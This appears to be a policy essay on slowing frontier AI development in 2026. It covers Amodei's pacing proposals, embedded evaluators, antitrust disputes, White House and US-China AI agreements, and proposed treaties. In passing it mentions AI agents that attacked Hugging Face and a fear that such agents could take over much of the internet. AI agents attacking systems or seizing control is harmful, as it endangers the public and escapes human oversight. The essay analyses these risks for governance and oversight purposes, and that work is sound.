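A few months later the government forced companies to delay some releases. Fortune (2026) reports that in the two months before late July, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. The administration had published few rules, so the companies could not plan for its orders, and keeping a model from customers did not stop its developer from training the next one. But the orders showed that the government could restrict two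 competitors within weeks without first getting them to agree.

### What the companies promised in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month and had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Three days after Coxon's accusation, an interviewer asked OpenAI's Sam Altman why he did not sit down with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan. "I think that will happen," Altman said (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

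Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that AI systems had greatly sped up work on their successors since roughly the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

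His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains models and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, they coordinate with authoritarian governments.

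Anthropic had therefore promised to let outsiders watch it but not yet to slow down. Limits on speed belonged to the second step, which depended on other companies and, for some kinds of coordination, on the government. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without requiring officials to join the talks.

Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Hassabis was also supportive. Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post did not commit his company to anything. OpenAI's proposals, published days earlier, included national safety requirements and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. ABC News reported that the company was willing to work with other developers with or without government support.

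Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News. He and Amodei were partly talking about different things. A company can admit evaluators, hold back a model or spend more on safety on its own. It needs legal protection only when it agrees with competitors on how fast they will all develop AI, and that agreement is what would assure each company that the others were slowing down.

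Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, reported on 21 September, which claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. The executives' public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since people who fear the same danger may say similar things. But the suit gives the companies good reason to have lawyers approve any further conversation about the pace of development.

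AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, but the government offered them little protection. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and for antitrust exemptions at the same time. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

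The government pushed aircraft companies to settle in 1917 because it wanted aircraft. When several AI companies wanted limits in 2026, the government suspected them of wanting to form a cartel. Cigarette companies had faced similar suspicion, but Congress had its own reasons to take their commercials off the air.

The administration preferred a voluntary accord. At the end of September, six AI companies signed one with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This extended part of Amodei's first step to his competitors, but auditors can check compliance with a speed limit only if someone has set one.

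### Five principles and a six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November, outlined a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company.
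4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match.

Under the first three, the government would mainly learn what companies were doing. The last two would restrict the race itself, and the fifth could stop a company altogether. Much would depend on who set the thresholds and who decided that safety had improved enough. If the companies made those decisions, the law would be little stronger than the policy Anthropic rewrote in February.

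Under the law, each company would owe a duty to the government instead of relying on a pact with its competitors. That would avoid much of the antitrust problem, as the ban on cigarette commercials did, and a company that complied would not need to trust its rivals. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had obeyed the law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and they make it harder to read the proposal as a bid for legal protection.

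Amodei's suggested speed limit was a waiting period during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei called the 14-day period an experiment and said it might get longer.

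A waiting period matters more as research speeds up. If each generation of models takes 180 days to build and work on the next begins only after the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8% and a 90-day wait by 50%. If AI systems cut the building time to 20 days, the 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 70% and the 90-day wait by 450%. However fast research became, a 90-day wait would limit development to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait to about 26.

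A company could keep working with its previous model during the wait, so the limit would be looser in practice. A regulator would also have to define which models count as new. Otherwise a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small updates.

Anthropic took other steps without waiting for Congress. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 more.

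Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. Anthropic's share price still rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so the delay does not seem to have alarmed investors.

### What had changed by December

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who could undo it |
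|---|---|---|
| METR evaluators inside Anthropic | Six, since October | Anthropic |
| Training of Anthropic's next models | Postponed until at least January | Anthropic |
| Wait before new models help build others | 14 days at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Signed by six companies, voluntary | Any signatory, for itself |
| Antitrust exemption | None | Congress, if it passed one |
| Federal law on pacing | Proposed by Amodei | Congress, if it passed one |

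Of its promises, Anthropic most clearly kept the one about independent evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the METR team has access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. But the company can still withhold the evidence behind those conclusions, as its redactions in November showed. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

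Release dates showed little sign of a slowdown. OpenAI was rolling out GPT-5.6 in the summer and introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, two months after Altman said the company could not push capabilities much further without more progress on safety. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 over roughly the same period. These dates are a poor test of the September promises because developers may have done much of the work on the autumn models before making them. The start dates of training runs would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

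METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If that rate held for a year and the delay stopped all progress for six of the 52 weeks, Anthropic would still advance about 1.77 times as far (2 × 46/52) as it would have at the earlier rate. The delay may nonetheless allow useful time for safety work.

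Not every competitor had slowed down. The day before Amodei's second essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed recent advances in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving itself. Google could use Anthropic's six weeks to gain ground without breaking any promise.

### Whether Anthropic should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but still thinks he is the wrong person to design the rules. Karpf objects that Anthropic's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them once they get in its way. For example, mandatory tests like those Anthropic already runs would cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic. Karpf would rather have the government write the rules and hold companies liable for harm.

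The evidence since September only partly supports him. Anthropic postponed a training run while its rivals were free to continue, which is hard to explain as a commercial advantage. But it adopted a waiting period less than a quarter of the minimum its chief executive recommended. It also went ahead with its share listing, which Karpf had taken as a sign that its commercial ambitions came first.

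Karpf also expects companies to capture the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors and that they can impose large fines. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their salary may soon want a job there, and so may hesitate to offend the company.

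Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and that METR will publish its results. These conditions address ownership and censorship, but not the possibility that evaluators will later take jobs at the company. Banning them from joining it for a year or two after assessing it would help with that, as would a common fund that paid evaluators without letting any one company choose them.

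The arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is easier to criticise. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and Accenture makes money by helping other businesses use AI. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic partly concedes Karpf's point by proposing a federal law under which the government would require evaluators instead of leaving each company to invite them.

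Others object more to the exemption than to the evaluators. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for one a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. The profits that followed the cigarette ban show why they might worry. But a company can gain from a rule that also protects the public, so profits alone would not show that a slowdown was a bad idea. Stronger evidence would be that companies used the slowdown to raise prices or shut out new competitors and produced few safety results.

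On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the commitments Anthropic dropped in February. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they may agree that Anthropic is inconsistent without agreeing on what it should do instead.

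Amodei defends staying near the front as a way to influence other companies. In Part 2 he writes that recruits often choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

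Mowshowitz doubts that the trade is worthwhile. He thinks Anthropic pushes its competitors to race faster as well as to adopt better safety practices, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei himself weakens the case for leading when he says that a company in second place can still push others to improve, though less strongly. His promise to stop also lets Anthropic judge when the condition has been met, much as OpenAI's charter let OpenAI decide when a rival deserved its help.

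A federal law would take that decision away from any single company. It could bind Google, OpenAI and Meta on the same day, so none of them would have to slow down first, but it could not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

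## What the United States and China could agree, and what they have agreed so far

If an American law slowed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The third step of Amodei's plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", which could prevent that. He thinks this step can begin before the first two are complete.

Proposals for a deal between Washington and Beijing range from a ban on a few dangerous uses of AI to a treaty that would stop most work on more capable models. By early December 2026, the two governments had announced something much closer to the limited ban than to the treaty.

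### Limits that would let the race continue

Amodei's September essay sets out three levels of international agreement. The least demanding is a ban on narrow dangerous uses, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons. Both governments would give up little by agreeing to that example, and neither would have much reason to cheat, since terrorists could attack either country. The ban could therefore last without strict inspections or penalties. But it would hardly affect the race, because developers could obey it and still build more capable models as fast as they liked. A ban on AI cyberattacks would be harder to keep, because both governments carry out such attacks and victims often can't prove who was responsible.

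The next level is testing before release. If both countries used the same tests and exchanged the results, they would have shared evidence of danger, which could help them agree on the facts. But testing before release does not cover models that developers use only internally, and a company that wants AI to speed up its research can get much of that benefit without releasing a model.

The most demanding level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would address the commitment problem by making sudden shifts in power less likely. In Powell's model, rivals fight when power is about to shift by more than peace would save them. If a breakthrough would move 0.5 of the prize to the leader at once, and peace would save 0.4, no promise can hold. If a speed limit spread the same shift over two periods, each step would move 0.25 of the prize, and a deal could hold as long as peace saved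 more than that at each step.

A speed limit would also be the hardest of the three to check, because inspectors would have to find out whether a company was using one model to build the next. Amodei calls evaluators with employee-like access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. That may work within one country, but Beijing would hardly trust an American evaluator's word, and Anthropic would not want Chinese evaluators to see its training methods. If one side caught the other cheating, its most credible penalty would be to lift its own limit.

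Amodei also hopes that coordinated pacing can preserve the American lead. China would then be agreeing to stay behind while the limit lasted. It would probably want something in return, as Japan did when it accepted a smaller navy in 1922.

### A pause with an end date

In *Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, begin a verified pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The six years between the agreement and the pause would leave time for the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues thought verification needed.

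Verification addresses the commitment problem by letting each side make its pause conditional on the other's. If one side cheated, the main penalty would be that the other resumed work. But the pause would last five years, more than three times as long as the deal lasted in Gan's main example.

The plan is also vulnerable to domestic politics. At least two American presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036, would fall between the agreement and the restart, and any new president could withdraw. The naval limits of 1922 lasted 14 years, so an agreement lasting 11 years is plausible, although a country could break out of limits on AI much faster than it could break out of limits on battleships.

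Because the pause would have a fixed end date, a country could also develop new methods in secret during 2039 to be ahead when the pause ended. The other side would have little time to detect this, and its only threat would be to restart a few months early. To reduce this temptation, the agreement would need rules for the period after 2040, such as a continued speed limit or guaranteed access to the other side's models.

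The start date may matter more. *Plan A* allows three more years of racing before any agreement. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, one country may have a large lead by 2029 and see less reason to sign.

### A treaty against superintelligence

In 2025 Aaron Scher and his colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that accepted three main limits:

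- **Training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Inspectors would monitor training runs above 10<sup>22</sup>.
- **Chips.** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.
- **Research.** Governments would prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify.

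People could go on using existing AI systems. Penalties would begin with measures such as trade restrictions, and in the most serious cases the coalition could disable or destroy data centres.

The limits on training and chips support each other. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed perform about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a secret training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take them about four years. But if better methods each year halved the computation needed, then after three years the same chips could produce the same result in six months. The treaty therefore has to restrict research as well, although much of it needs too few chips for inspectors to notice.

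This draft does more than the other proposals to prevent a breakout. It also ties the threat of sabotage to an early red line, like the one MIRI proposed as an alternative to MAIM's. But the coalition could not easily make a credible threat of force against the United States or China, as it could against a small country, so those two would still depend mainly on each other's fear of a renewed race.

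Scher and his colleagues thought the treaty would work technically if countries adopted it at the time, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. The technical case for the treaty weakens as models improve. A government that signs also has to trust whoever later decides that superintelligence is no longer premature.

### What the two governments have announced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After their first summit, in Beijing, Trump told reporters that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) reports that when someone asked which guardrails, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time."

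US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the talks the countries' first AI dialogue, but the Biden administration had held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

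Trump played down these efforts, saying on 24 September that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later, both governments confirmed that they had set up the dialogue and agreed to create the channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both under its seventh item. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

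Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This resembles Amodei's second level, but exchanging advice on testing does not commit either government to require tests.

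The two governments described their next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, quite differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Next exchange "by November 2026" | Next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | Both sides agreed to create it | Both sides agreed to create it |
| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen) | Trump said both leaders thought them a good idea | Not mentioned |
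| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Bessent said both leaders agreed | Not mentioned, though Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump's interview with NBC. He said he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that held the technology back. The guardrails were therefore a shared interest at most, and nobody could have checked whether either country kept to them.

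Bessent announced the military agreement on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. Under the first, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while under the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A drone that chose its own targets during a battle would break the first rule but might comply with the second if a human had ordered the operation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

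The narrower version has a precedent. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders can easily promise this because they have little wish to hand that decision to a machine, but an army that fears losing a fast-moving battle might want to automate much more.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks, but it mentions no military agreement. Bessent may still be right, because the summary is short and China may have accepted the principle without wanting to announce it. But breaking a promise that China has not publicly acknowledged would do little damage to its reputation.

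It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) listed it as still to come. Two days later the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, where Bessent had said the dialogue would advance, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, but there is no sign that specialists compared tests.

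Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to discuss unresolved trade issues there, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of their trade truce. Trade talks could still help with AI if, for example, the United States offered lower tariffs in return for Chinese participation in joint tests. A less ambitious but useful result would be a list of the incidents each side must report and the names of the officials who would respond.

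### Tighter controls on both sides

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best chip China could buy was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, which required a licence. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips.

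Tighter controls may slow a Chinese breakout, but they could also make one harder to detect. When a Chinese company rents computing power abroad, the data centre's owner has records of how much the company uses. If the company moves to Chinese chips at home, American officials lose that information. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in a negotiation, but Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests that the administration does not want to trade that lead away.

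China is preparing its own controls. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict deploying the listed models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

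The draft is partly competitive, since it could help China keep useful technology from its rivals. It could also make a later agreement easier to carry out. Officials who license exports have to know which companies hold which models and where the models run, and a government needs the same information to enforce limits at home. American chip licences could help in a similar way. But neither government has offered to share its licensing records with the other.

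### Whether talks like these lead anywhere

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also began with small steps. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two countries agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Some analysts see similar promise in the 2026 summits. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that talks between officials and militaries could make the relationship more durable than friendship between two leaders would (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

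The incident channel could be useful even without an agreement to limit AI. Suppose that AI agents on American servers attack Chinese hospitals, and Beijing thinks the attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. Suppose also that American officials would send a warning after 90% of accidents, and would send a false one to disguise 30% of deliberate attacks. A warning would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate from 50% to 25%, which might be enough to prevent retaliation.

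Over time, reports of accidents might also convince both governments that they face the same danger. But a country that reports an accident admits a weakness and may reveal what its models can do. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would require a report, and a government that can choose what to report will probably report the incidents its rival has already noticed. The other side also has to answer, and China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

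The hotline's history can equally support a pessimistic reading. The Soviet Union had roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads when it agreed to the line and about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. The two countries got better at avoiding an accidental war while their arms race continued. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" on AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, also thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks.

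The evidence so far fits the pessimistic reading better. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and nothing the governments have announced limits how fast anyone may train a model. But it is too early to judge the AI dialogue a failure, since it was only about three months old in December, and it took nine years to get from the hotline to limits on missiles. The more serious worry is that in an AI race there may not be nine years in which to agree on limits.

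### Other countries and open models

A deal between the United States and China would depend on several other countries. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to help track chips and the machines that make them. Data centres elsewhere would also have to be open to inspection. Chips that a Chinese company rented in a third country would not appear in a count of chips in China, and American inspectors would have no automatic right to see them.

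Other countries could also take the lead while the United States and China paused. Suppose a developer in a third country is two years behind when a five-year pause begins. Even at half the frontier's former pace, it would catch up after four years. The United States and China would then have to bring the third country's government into the deal or end the pause early.

Together, they would have considerable power to do the first. They could make chips available only to countries that accepted inspection. They could also act through the UN Security Council, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed on AI in September. The United States and China can each veto any resolution against them, but if they agreed and no other permanent member objected, the Council could bind every other country.

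Many governments would resent rules written by the two countries that had created the danger. The Toda Peace Institute, which criticises Amodei's idea of a coalition of democracies, wants the UN General Assembly to begin a process on verifying frontier AI before the next big advance. Under its proposal, the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would play a central part in setting the standards, and a body with wider legitimacy would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This might win broader support, but almost 200 governments would take longer to agree than two. A possible compromise is to follow the nuclear test ban of 1963, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated among themselves before inviting other countries to join, and more than 100 did.

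Openly released models are a harder problem, because anyone can download and alter them. A deal could prevent new releases but could not recall models already released. If the best open model were nine months behind the frontier when a pause began, every country and criminal group with enough chips could build on that model. They could also remove its safeguards, so a ban on dangerous uses would have to be enforced against millions of users instead of a few companies.

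Open release helps a settlement in one way, because a rival can examine the model directly instead of trusting its developer's test results. But it also helps followers catch up, which shortens the time available to respond to a breakout. Testing before release matters most for open models, because their developers cannot withdraw them after finding a dangerous flaw, as they could with a closed model.

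Restricting open models would take away an important source of China's influence abroad. Roytburg describes Beijing as using open-source AI to win over the rest of the world, and the draft export controls exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. If Washington wanted China to stop releasing its most capable models, it would probably have to offer access to chips or to American models in return.
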